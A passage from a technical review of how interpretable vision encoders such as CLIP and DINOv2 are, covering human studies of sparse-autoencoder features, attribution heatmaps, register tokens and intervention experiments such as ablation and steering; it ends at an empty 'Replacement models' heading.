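The test's design may favour the supervised models in two ways. First, these models learned from class labels, and the test used ImageNet photographs and features chosen for their importance to ImageNet classes. Second, people who don't understand a feature may just click on the main object, which would work well for a model whose important features lie on the object but fail for features like the "elsewhere" concepts that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2, which are active everywhere except on the object. Colin and colleagues ran a control with uninformative images on the older test but don't report one for their own. Clicks from people who had seen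 no explanation would show how much of each score comes from guessing the main object.

### What goes with higher scores

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. The rank correlations between the three interpretability measures and ImageNet accuracy range from −0.48 to −0.60, and those with segmentation from −0.54 to −0.77. None is statistically significant, but with only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant in an exact test. The data are therefore compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong trade-off. The correlations with performance at grouping patches into objects are close to zero.

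Two properties did go with higher scores. One is how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the image, which correlated at 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The scoring formula can't have caused the link with pointing, since it penalizes compact features more. The paper's explanation is that a compact feature gives people something definite to look at, while a diffuse one leaves them guessing what a large region has in common.

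The other property is agreement with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlations were 0.84 to 0.85 on one dataset of human similarity judgments and 0.6 to 0.71 on another. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, showed no clear relation, and neither did attending to the same parts of an image as people do. The evidence for broad categories is weaker than the evidence for compactness. None of the correlations for broad categories reaches 0.89, and the study calculated more than two dozen correlations, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

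DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by about 8 points on pointing with either heatmap method. Colin and colleagues suggest that DINOv3's training, which protects the patch tokens, made its features more local. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in training data and patch size.

### Comparing features with annotations

Human studies are expensive to repeat for every new SAE. Klotz and colleagues instead use labels that people have already attached to images, either attributes of birds (the CUB dataset) or objects in everyday scenes (COCO). For each label, they look for up to three features that are active on the labelled images and on few others. They score the match with

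$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{labelled images where a feature is active}}{\text{labelled images}+\text{images where a feature is active}}$$

Suppose 100 images show a striped belly. A feature active on 60 of them and on 10 other images scores $120/170\approx0.71$. If a second feature is active on 30 more of the striped-belly images and on 5 more images without one, the pair scores $180/205\approx0.88$. Allowing several features matters because SAEs often split a concept among them.

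A feature matched to a label could still be responding to something that often appears with it. For example, a feature matched to "ball" might respond to tennis scenes. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as changing a bird's breast from plain to spotted or removing an umbrella from a street. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their perturbation score counts how often features matched to the added attribute switch on and features matched to the removed attribute switch off, then subtracts the changes in the wrong direction.

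An untrained SAE and random activations scored close to zero on this test and clearly below trained SAEs on matching. That makes these measures more trustworthy than average monosemanticity. But every SAE scored well below linear probes trained for each label on the same CLIP embeddings, so the embeddings contain information about the labels that the SAEs don't isolate in a few features.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's embeddings of birds, matching improved up to 2,048 entries, but the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. The decline was milder for DINOv2, and one type of SAE kept improving. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which conflicts with Pach and colleagues' finding that wider dictionaries are better. The two studies use different measures of quality, and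 features are less likely to pass the image-editing test by luck.

When features are scored against annotations, one that represents something nobody labelled scores nothing. A feature for orange plumage also scores lower if the label specifies orange on the upper parts only.

### A language model in place of the participant

Chiaburu and colleagues automate both naming a feature and predicting its activations. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a vision-language model caption every cell. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images and names the feature. It then uses that name to predict the activations in ten other images, half of which activate the feature strongly. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Shuffling the captions lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions do contain information about the feature's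 activations.

The check against people covered only two features. On the 14 images that could be scored, the model's results correlated with the participants' at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across three encoders, three datasets and three types of SAE. They did not correlate strongly with monosemanticity, reconstruction accuracy or how close to perpendicular the dictionary entries were. Chiaburu and colleagues take this as evidence that the sparse, nearly perpendicular dictionaries of the linear representation hypothesis aren't guaranteed to mean anything to people. The general point is sound, but two of their three SAE types were hardly sparse. The TopK type, which had the lowest average score (0.08), kept 20% of its 12,288 entries active for each patch, or about 2,460, compared with 38 in Colin and colleagues' study. The sparsest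 type, with about 100 active entries, had the highest average score (0.35).

### Is the test measuring the encoder or the dictionary?

These SAE studies all evaluate features that a separately trained dictionary extracts from the encoder. A low score could mean that the encoder organises information in a way people can't follow, or that the dictionary divided it up badly.

Chiaburu and colleagues found that, with the ordinary type of SAE, SigLIP had the highest language-model score of the three encoders on every dataset and a standard vision transformer had the lowest. With the sparsest type, SigLIP came last on every dataset. The encoders were the same, so the ranking must depend on the dictionary. The gap between SAEs and linear probes in Klotz and colleagues' study also supports this conclusion.

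*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with ones in which some weights stay frozen at random values. When small probes used five features at a time, the partly random SAEs trailed by only 3 to 8%. Such tests can evidently give good scores to a dictionary whose directions were never learned.

Colin and colleagues checked whether differences between the SAEs could explain the encoders' ranking. They used the same SAE training recipe for every encoder. Reconstruction accuracy didn't explain the ranking, since SigLIP's SAE reconstructed its tokens best (90% of the variance) and the SAEs for the top-ranked supervised models did worst (about 71%). The researchers also retrained each SAE from a different random start and kept only features with a reasonably close match in the second run. Between 50% and 84% of features qualified. With only those features, no model's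 pointing score moved by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed on top.

These checks make it unlikely that the ranking came from one unlucky SAE training run. The ranking could still change with a different type of SAE, since the same recipe can suit one encoder better than another. The finding is best read as applying to these encoders when viewed through this type of SAE. Repeating the pointing task with two or three other types would largely show whether the ranking depends on that choice.

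### Building sparsity into training

A model whose own outputs are sparse needs no separate dictionary. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) modifies CLIP's training by widening the final embedding 72-fold, to 55,296 coordinates, and setting negative values to zero. After training with the contrastive loss, well under 1% of coordinates were active for a typical input. In small trials, removing negative values without widening the embedding hurt accuracy, so the two changes were needed together.

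Two sparse models and a dense one were trained on the same 2.2 billion image-text pairs. Sparse+ is the sparser of the two sparse models because it has a lower cap on the scale $t$ in CLIP's loss. Retrieval is the share of COCO captions or images for which the model ranks the right match first.

| Model | Active coordinates | Zero-shot, average of six datasets (%) | ImageNet (%) | Finding the image (%) | Finding the caption (%) |
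|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 75.1 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Sparse | 0.66% | 75.6 | 77.1 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Sparse+ | 0.47% | 75.1 | 77.0 | 41.8 | 57.0 |

This is better evidence about the performance lost to interpretability than a correlation over six unrelated models, because architecture and data are nearly the same. Classification performance barely fell on average. Retrieval performance fell by 2 to 6 points, with a larger drop for the sparser model. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse embeddings mostly represent the main subject, whereas COCO captions usually mention several. The sparse models also have 14% more parameters in the image encoder, which may have hidden some of the loss.

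The evidence that the coordinates are interpretable is weaker. It consists of examples and a coherence measure called Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the same feature. On ImageNet, Sparse+ scored 0.559 and two publicly available SAEs for CLIP scored about 0.52, against a baseline of 0.485 for the whole dataset. Those SAEs were trained on other CLIP models, so an SAE trained on the dense model in the table would have been a fairer comparison. Clarity also doesn't measure whether people can predict or name what the coordinates respond to. The pointing task used on SAE features would work on the coordinates too.

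## Attributing a representation to parts of the image

The pointing task scores people's clicks against a heatmap, so its results depend on the method that made the heatmap. The heatmap is an attribution map, which scores each part of an image by how much it contributed to some output. Researchers designed most attribution methods for classifiers, which output a number for every class. An encoder outputs a vector (of 768 numbers, for example), and there is no single way to score how much each patch contributed to the whole vector.

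### Choosing a number to explain

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) points out that without labels, nothing determines which component of the output to explain, and single components often don't correspond to anything meaningful. Someone therefore has to turn the output vector into one number before attributing it to parts of the image.

For CLIP, the obvious number is the image's similarity to a caption, but that still leaves a choice. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how papers adapt one popular method, describes some that explain the raw similarity and others that explain the softmax probability over a list of captions. With the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", the probability $P$ of "dog" changes with a token $v$ as

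$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial v}=t\,P(1-P)\left(\frac{\partial s_{\text{dog}}}{\partial v}-\frac{\partial s_{\text{cat}}}{\partial v}\right)$$

where $s$ is the similarity to each caption and $t$ is CLIP's scale. A patch of fur that raises both similarities equally gets credit when the raw similarity is the target, but none when the probability is.

DINOv2 has no captions to compare an image with, so attribution needs another score. One option is the similarity between the vectors of the altered and original images, which gives high scores to the parts that keep the vector close to the original. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) argues that a part can score well just by moving the vector away from meaningless noise. It instead measures similarity to a chosen set of images, such as a few labelled dogs. Another option is the activation of one sparse-autoencoder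 feature. Fel and colleagues used this score when they found that an "elsewhere" concept active on the grass depends on the rabbit.

### A case with an exact answer

If the chosen number is a plain sum, attribution is simple. Take an encoder with four patch tokens $v_1,\dots,v_4$ whose global embedding is their average. Its dot product with a caption vector $y$ is

$$s=\tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}v_i\cdot y$$

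If the four products are 8, 0, −2 and 2, the score is 2, and the tokens contribute 2, 0, −0.5 and 0.5 to it. Setting one token's product to zero changes the score by exactly that token's contribution.

The split still depends on a baseline, the value that counts as "nothing there". The figures above use zero. With a baseline of 2 for every token, the contributions become 1.5, −0.5, −1 and 0, which add up to zero because the image's score equals the baseline's score. The second token now counts against the caption, although the image has not changed.

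Even an exact split shows how much each token contributes, not each pixel, because attention has already moved information between the tokens. Suppose a dog patch and a lawn patch have values of 8 and 0, and attention then adds half the dog's value to the lawn token. The tokens now have values of 8 and 4, so their average, the score, is 6, and the split gives 4 to the dog token and 2 to the lawn token. But the lawn's pixels contributed nothing, since erasing the lawn would leave the score at 6, while erasing the dog would bring it to zero. Real encoders also recompute their attention weights when the pixels change, which makes a pixel's influence harder to trace. The same caution applies to Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of CLIP's embedding into contributions from heads and patches.

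### Four families of methods

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, extends the exact split to nonlinear networks. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input $b$, often a black image, to the real input $x$, and accumulates the gradient of the score $f$ along the way:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The contributions add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, a property called completeness. When $f$ is a weighted sum, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the formula gives each input's exact contribution.

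Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) gives the example $f=x_1+x_1x_2^2$, which equals 10 at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 4 to the first input and 6 to the second. The Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added, assigns 5.5 and 4.5. Both methods are complete, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. Multiplying each input by its gradient takes less computation but isn't complete, since it gives 10 and 18, which sum to 28.

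Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, whose layers output a stack of feature maps $A^k$, one per channel. It weights each map by the average gradient of the score $F$ over the $Z$ positions in the map, adds the maps up and sets negative results to zero:

$$M=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_i\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_i}$$

To use it on a transformer, researchers arrange the patch tokens in their original grid and treat each coordinate as a channel. In the four-patch example, the result is 2, 0, 0 and 0.5, which is the exact split with negative values set to zero. If the score comes from the summary token alone, the final patch tokens don't affect it and their gradient is zero, so implementations usually use the tokens entering the last layer.

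Attention rollout uses no gradients. It averages the attention weights of all heads in layer $L$ into a matrix $A_L$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies through the layers:

$$R_L=\tfrac12(A_L+I)\,R_{L-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

The map is the summary token's row of the final matrix. Rollout gives the same map for "a dog" and "a lawn" because its formula doesn't include a score. It also ignores the values that the attention weights multiply. For example, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the result, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5.

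Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network as relevance, aiming to keep the total constant from layer to layer. At a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies two computed quantities, the weights and the values. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, gives half the relevance to each and treats the softmax as linear near its current value. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but other splits would also preserve the total.

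Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the score changes. Occlusion slides a blank square over the image, and RISE applies thousands of random masks. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) instead weakens attention inside CLIP to one group of patches at a time and records how far the caption similarity falls.

### Pairs of regions and words in CLIP

With the caption held fixed, CLIP's similarity score depends only on the image, so any of these methods can produce a heatmap for it. The heatmap doesn't show which word each region matched. Suppose the caption is "a dog with a ball", and the dog region contributes 2 to the score through the word "dog" while the ball region contributes 2 through "ball". If CLIP had instead matched the dog region to "ball" and the ball region to "dog", each region's total would still be 2 and the heatmap would look the same. Distinguishing these cases requires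 a score for every pair of region and word.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive such scores for any differentiable model that compares the outputs of two separate encoders by a dot product. Let $f(a,b)$ be the similarity of image $a$ and caption $b$, with a black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$ as baselines. They start from

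$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

which removes whatever the image or the caption contributes alone. Because neither encoder depends on the other's input, this quantity is exactly the sum of the terms

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_kJ^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

Here $J^a_{ki}$ is the gradient of the image embedding's coordinate $k$ with respect to input coordinate $i$, averaged along the straight path from the baseline, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the same for text. Adding up the terms for one patch and one word gives the score for that pair.

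The scores sum to CLIP's similarity only if the baselines have similarities near zero. That is doubtful, because CLIP often gives clearly positive similarities to images and captions that don't match. It seems safer to read the scores as explaining the four-term difference. In practice, Moeller and colleagues also compute the scores for tokens near the end of each encoder, and they acknowledge that these tokens are no longer strictly tied to their positions.

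The scores were tested by taking the words for an object in a COCO caption and checking whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the object's box. With OpenAI's CLIP it did 79.0% of the time, compared with 38.1% when the same hidden patch and word vectors were multiplied directly. A CLIP trained on LAION reached 63.3%, and fine-tuning it on COCO with the usual contrastive loss raised this to 83.2%. In photographs with two different objects, a word's score was positive for its own object in 97.1% of cases and negative for the other object in 65.6%. A mismatch between a word and a region therefore often lowers the similarity CLIP computes between the image and the caption.

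About half of the worst failures came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as baseball fields and bathrooms. The scores in these cases may be wrong, or they may be correct because the CLIP model uses, for example, the field to recognise the bat.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, obtain pairwise scores by masking. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of patches and words, records the similarity each time, and fits

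$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

where $M$ is the set of patches and words left visible. A CLIP model with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, so the fit can need a great many masked inputs. CLIP's design makes them cheap, because the encoders process 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions separately, and these combine into a million similarities. In one example, the strongest pair linked the word "doll" to a patch that contained the written word "dollar".

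To test the methods against known answers, Baniecki, Muschalik and their co-authors joined four labelled photographs into a grid and measured how much of each name's score fell on the right photograph. An ordinary heatmap gives one set of scores for all four names, so it can hardly do better than a quarter. With four names, Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based heatmap method for CLIP, scored 0.28. The best version of FIxLIP that uses weighted Banzhaf interactions scored 0.85, and Moeller and colleagues' method scored 0.92. FIxLIP was better than Moeller and colleagues' method at finding which sets of patches and words change the similarity most when removed. Baniecki and Muschalik's team thinks the other method did worse there because it omits the separate effects of patches and words, and the interactions within the image and within the text.

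The metagame of Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli extends an existing heatmap method to score each pair of a word and an image patch, by removing words and recording how each patch's score changes. Suppose a patch scores 0.1 with neither word, 0.5 with "dog" alone, 0.2 with "ball" alone and 0.6 with both. Averaging over the two orders of adding the words credits "dog" with 0.4 and "ball" with 0.1. On the four-name test with another CLIP model, the metagame raised Grad-ECLIP's score from 0.25 to 0.84 and an attention-based heatmap's score from 0.25 to 0.90. The heatmaps evidently varied with the words in the right way, which a single map for the whole caption couldn't show.

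*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies pairwise scores outside interpretability, to experiments that track where people look in a picture as they hear or read a sentence.

### Attention maps and the tokens that spoiled them

In 2021, Caron and colleagues published attention maps in which heads in DINO's last layer picked out the main object, often following its outline closely, although DINO was trained without labels. The maps are evidence that the summary token draws heavily on tokens located at the object. Determining whether those tokens represent the object as a unit requires a further test, such as Li and colleagues' same-object probe.

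Maps from later encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP, had bright spots scattered over plain background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Timothée Darcet and colleagues, 2023) traced the spots to the outlier tokens that Ro and colleagues later studied in CLIP. These tokens have very high norms (vector lengths) and attract much of the summary token's attention.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) tested how much one such token holds about the whole image in DINOv2-Large. A linear probe on an outlier token classified ImageNet photographs with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image and 85.6% for the summary token. The spots in the attention map therefore correctly show where the summary token reads from, and they are misleading only if we assume that a token in the sky describes the sky.

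The 2023 remedy was to train the encoder with registers, like those in the DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied. In a DINOv2 trained with four registers, the patch tokens had no outliers, and all the high norms were in the registers. But this requires retraining the encoder from scratch.

Jiang and colleagues added a register to an already trained model. In a Base-size CLIP model, outliers appear after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at the outlier positions. They searched the early layers for such neurons. While the encoder ran, they copied each neuron's highest activation to an added blank token and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier then formed in the added token. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered zero-shot accuracy by about 20%, so the encoder needs the large values somewhere.

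The added token improved a method that locates objects by comparing DINOv2's patch features. The method's success rate on the VOC 2007 dataset rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% it reaches with a DINOv2 trained with registers. With CLIP's features, the rate rose only from 30.8% to 30.9%.

Results for the attention maps themselves are more mixed, and a map that looks cleaner is not always more accurate. When Jiang and colleagues turned the maps into outlines of the object, the average overlap with the true outline was 38.3% for the original DINOv2, 38.9% with the added token and 33.9% for the model trained with registers. For CLIP, the overlap rose from 34.7% to 40.0%.

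They also moved outliers onto written words in photographs made to fool CLIP. This reduced the attacks' success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as covering the words did. An outlier therefore seems to erase most of what its own patch contained.

It is less clear how widespread the problem is. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines it across architectures and counts the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers. Every model has a top 2%, so this definition alone can't show that a model has abnormal tokens. The paper also compares how similar the outliers and the other tokens are to one another, which is more informative.

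### Testing the maps

A map can look convincing but have little to do with what the network learned. To test for this, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 replacing the trained weights with random ones and making the map again. If the map hardly changes, it must reflect the image or the architecture, for example by tracing edges. Tests of probes use untrained networks for a similar purpose. Passing the randomisation check is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still rank the patches wrongly. Others have criticised the check, including Alexander Binder and colleagues, whose 2023 paper describes the shortcomings of randomising a network from the top layer down.

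*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 methods for explaining the predicted classes of eight image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the objects have known outlines. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of photographs for which the map's highest point fell inside the box around the object, and the second is the percentage of the map's total that fell inside the object's outline. Saliency is the size of the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, VarGrad takes the gradient's variance over those copies, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with more complicated weights.

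| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (plain transformer) | Swin-B (attention within windows) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 82 / 44 | 65 / 30 | 62 / 29 | 66 / 38 |
| SmoothGrad | 97 / 46 | 85 / 40 | 79 / 37 | 92 / 45 |
| VarGrad | 98 / 58 | 76 / 40 | 71 / 39 | 92 / 57 |
| Grad-CAM | 98 / 58 | 93 / 56 | 100 / 51 | 55 / 27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 97 / 51 | 49 / 44 | 100 / 50 | 56 / 30 |
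| Random | 61 / 18 | 61 / 18 | 61 / 18 | 61 / 18 |

The box measure is very lenient, since the average box covers 59% of the picture. Grad-CAM gets a perfect score on Swin-B even though its map puts only about half of its total attribution on the object. Rankings of the methods also carried over poorly between architectures, with an average correlation of 0.35 between two classifiers (1 would mean identical rankings).

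The methods also differed in how stable their maps were under small changes to the input. Rollout's maps changed very little on ViT-B/16, but they were already nearly flat. Grad-CAM++ was stable on ResNet-50 but very unstable on ViT-B/16, probably because computing its weights involves dividing by a quantity that can come close to zero.

Of the eight classifiers, ViT-B/16 is closest to the transformers in CLIP and DINOv2. On that model, Grad-CAM located objects best by both measures, but applying this result to caption or image similarities is an extrapolation. Both measures also assume that the classifier relies on the object. If it recognised boats by the water around them, a map that faithfully highlighted the water would score badly.

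The benchmark's more direct test of faithfulness did not distinguish between the methods. It removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the class score falls further when the removed pixels have higher attributions. The average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09 for every method on every classifier. Nishankar and colleagues limit the conclusion to their settings, two of which may have contributed to it. Each removal covered 224 of about 50,000 pixels, less than half a percent, so the class score probably changed little. They also took the absolute value of every map first, which would turn the −0.5 in the four-patch example into 0.5 and count evidence against a class as evidence for it.

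*HiLRP* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, likewise reports that this correlation is near zero for earlier methods. It compares 14 of them on 10 architectures and finds that each fails on at least one architecture family, although for rollout this partly means it can't be computed there.

Removing more patches does separate the methods. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blanks out all 196 patches of an image one by one, once from least to most important and once from most to least. With a good map, the class score should stay high for longer in the first case and fall quickly in the second. On ImageNet, the difference between the two average scores was 0.27 for rollout, 0.34 for LRP, 0.37 for a variant of Grad-CAM and 0.38 for BiCAM, the paper's own method. These figures show that some maps rank patches better than others, but they come largely from images with many blank patches,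 which may be unlike any the model was trained on.

Moeller and colleagues discuss this criticism of removal tests and add a test that uses natural inputs. They replaced an object's name in a caption with a plausible wrong one and checked whether the score for the object's region fell. It fell in 95.2% of 100 COCO examples they wrote by hand and in 74.1% of automatically generated ones.

### What was represented at the highlighted place

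Even a perfectly faithful map gives each location only one number, and very different tokens can have the same number. Suppose the vector for the caption "red collar" is $(1,1)$, where the first coordinate stands for red and the second for a collar. A token $(8,0)$, which contains only red, and a token $(0,8)$, which contains only a collar, both have a dot product of 8 with the caption, so the map highlights them equally. A token $(8,-8)$ scores zero and looks empty on the map, although it contains strong evidence for red and equally strong evidence against a collar.

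The link between "doll" and "dollar" is a real example of the same limit. The score identified the patch, but a person had to look at it to guess that CLIP was responding to the writing.

Choosing a better number to explain can narrow the possibilities. For example, we could explain the difference between the photograph's similarities to "a dog with a red collar" and "a dog with a blue collar". Anything that supports both captions equally then cancels out, including most of the evidence for a dog. If the collar is still highlighted, its token probably contains something that favours red over blue. The map doesn't show whether that is a red collar or just the colour red, or how the similarity would change if the collar were blue. Moeller and colleagues advise particular caution about such counterfactual conclusions because Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved fundamental limits on attribution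 methods.

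## Experiments on what the network and its readers use

To test whether information in an encoder's vectors is used, and not just readable, researchers change it inside the network and see what happens to the output. For a general-purpose encoder, "used" can mean that the encoder's own later layers depend on the information or that a reader attached to the encoder's output does.

### Depth that nothing reads

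Suppose one coordinate of every patch token after layer 8 equals the distance to the surface in that patch, so a linear probe recovers depth perfectly. Suppose also that no later attention head or MLP uses this coordinate or adds to it, so it reaches the output unchanged. If we set it to 3 metres everywhere, the other 767 coordinates stay the same. In practice they change slightly, because layer normalisation rescales each token according to all its coordinates.

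The later layers don't use the depth coordinate, so whether it is used depends on the head. If the only head is a segmentation head with zero weight on the coordinate, nothing uses it, even though the probe recovers depth perfectly. But a depth head that copies the coordinate would predict 3 metres for every patch once the coordinate is set to that value.

Conversely, later layers may use information that a reader can hardly get from the network's output. Li and colleagues suggested that DINOv2 uses position to separate objects and later discards it.

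### Ablation, patching, erasure and steering

Researchers ablate a unit by replacing its value with a constant, then compare the network's outputs on the same images with and without the replacement. The measured effect depends on the constant. Suppose a reader computes the score $2x+5$ from a feature $x$ that stays between 8 and 12 and averages 10. On an image where $x=12$, the score is 29. Replacing $x$ with its average lowers the score to 25, while replacing it with zero lowers it to 5. Of the 24 points lost with zero, 20 come from removing the feature's average contribution, which is the same for every image. In a nonlinear network, zero may also put later layers in a state that no photograph produces.

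If ablating a unit changes the output, the output depends on that unit for those images. If the output doesn't change, another unit may have had the same effect. For example, when a later layer computes $\max(x_1,x_2)$ and both values are 1, ablating either one alone has no effect.

Activation patching uses a value from another image instead of a constant. The researcher runs the network on a photograph of a dog with a red collar and stores the activations, then runs it on the same photograph with the collar edited to blue, copying one stored activation into this second run. If the answer changes from "blue" to "red", that activation carries a difference between the photographs that is enough to change the answer. Any other difference, such as lighting, is copied too, so the photographs need to be closely matched. The copied value comes from a real image, but it may never occur naturally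 alongside the other activations in the second run.

Concept erasure removes a property from the vectors. The simplest version takes a probe's direction $u$, scaled to length one, and subtracts the component along it:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u)\,u$$

A new probe may find the property along another direction, so the erasure often needs repeating. Once the average vector is the same for every value of the property, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, but the information may still be there. In the example of the two collars, where $R=(A,B)$ and the property is whether the colours differ, the average vector is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ in both cases. Linear erasure would remove nothing, although $R$ fully determines whether the colours differ. A reader that still works after erasure may therefore be using the property in nonlinear form, and one that fails may have needed other information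 that lay along the erased direction.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation vector, or sets an SAE feature to a high value. It shows that the output responds to the direction, but not that the direction affects the output at the strengths found in real images. Larger changes move the activation further from its normal range.

### Changing one sparse feature

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe an intervention that works with any reader:

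1. Encode a token $v$ into feature strengths $z$ and rebuild it as $\hat v=zD+b$.
2. Record the error $e=v-\hat v$.
3. Change one or more strengths, giving $z'$.
4. Rebuild the token from $z'$.
5. Add the error $e$ back.
6. Run the rest of the system on the original and the changed tokens, and compare.

Without the fifth step, the output would also change because the SAE rebuilds tokens imperfectly. With it, the new token is

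$$v'=v+(z'-z)D$$

so changing one feature moves the token along one dictionary direction and leaves everything else alone. Any part of the concept that lies in the error or in other features stays in place.

One study trained one SAE on layer 11 of a Base-size CLIP model and another on layer 11 of DINOv2. In a photograph of a blue jay, suppressing a CLIP feature for blue feathers changed a trained classifier's prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. For DINOv2, the study trained a linear segmentation head and suppressed a sand feature in every patch. The head then relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", while labels elsewhere in the picture hardly changed.

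These examples show that two heads use the features on the images shown. Stevens and colleagues conclude that SAE features are functionally independent in practice, but supporting that would require a count over many features and images. They also report features for Brazil and Germany in CLIP and found no reliable equivalents in DINOv2. They based that comparison on which images activate the features, so it shows which features the SAEs learned, not which ones either encoder uses.

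### Steering and ablating thousands of features in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features can steer CLIP's zero-shot output. They set a feature to a fixed strength in every patch and compared CLIP's probabilities over a vocabulary of 5,000 words before and after. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes in the words' probabilities. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about $10\times0.1^2=0.1$, which was their cutoff.

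In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested passed the cutoff, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. A sample of about 12,000 features, a quarter of the SAE's 49,152, gave access to about 550 words, while a sample of 192 neurons, a quarter of the layer's 768, gave access to about 50. That is about one word for every 22 features and one for every 4 neurons. The features cover more words because the dictionary is larger, and it would be useful to compare them with the same number of random directions.

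The strength used was 150, beyond which the output stopped changing. CLIP compares vectors after scaling them to length one, and for a very large push $\alpha$,

$$\frac{v+\alpha u}{\lVert v+\alpha u\rVert}\approx u$$

whatever the image $v$ was. A score at that strength may therefore mostly reflect which words lie near the feature's direction. Joseph and colleagues themselves suggest that pushing activations too far from their usual values could explain why many features had weak or scattered effects. Another reader makes such side effects visible. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that steering ordinary SAE features tends to give noisier pictures from UnCLIP, a generator that draws images from CLIP embeddings.

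Moderate steering can still be useful. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers CLIP's summary token in the last layer and reports higher accuracy on three datasets with a Large model, though the gains were smaller than with a Base model.

Joseph and colleagues' ablations are closer to a test of ordinary use. The task was to classify gender in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the misleading cue. They chose SAE features that were more active on blond people, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on the group with the lowest score. A strict rule selected the features that did best on both overall and worst-group accuracy. Ablating these raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to at most 81.1%, compared with at most 78.9% for neurons chosen the same way. The gain is probably six photographs, since the printed scores are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests a group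 of 180. It is also the best result across twelve layers and several SAEs. A looser rule, which let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%, raised the best result to 86.7%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% under the strict rule and to 36.6% under the looser one. The larger Waterbirds gain is similar to what Gandelsman and colleagues got from a Base model by removing location heads.

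Joseph and colleagues also tested typographic attacks. Setting 495 features to zero raised accuracy on three collections of attacked images, from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. CLIP's zero-shot classifier evidently uses some of the information in those features.

### Replacement models

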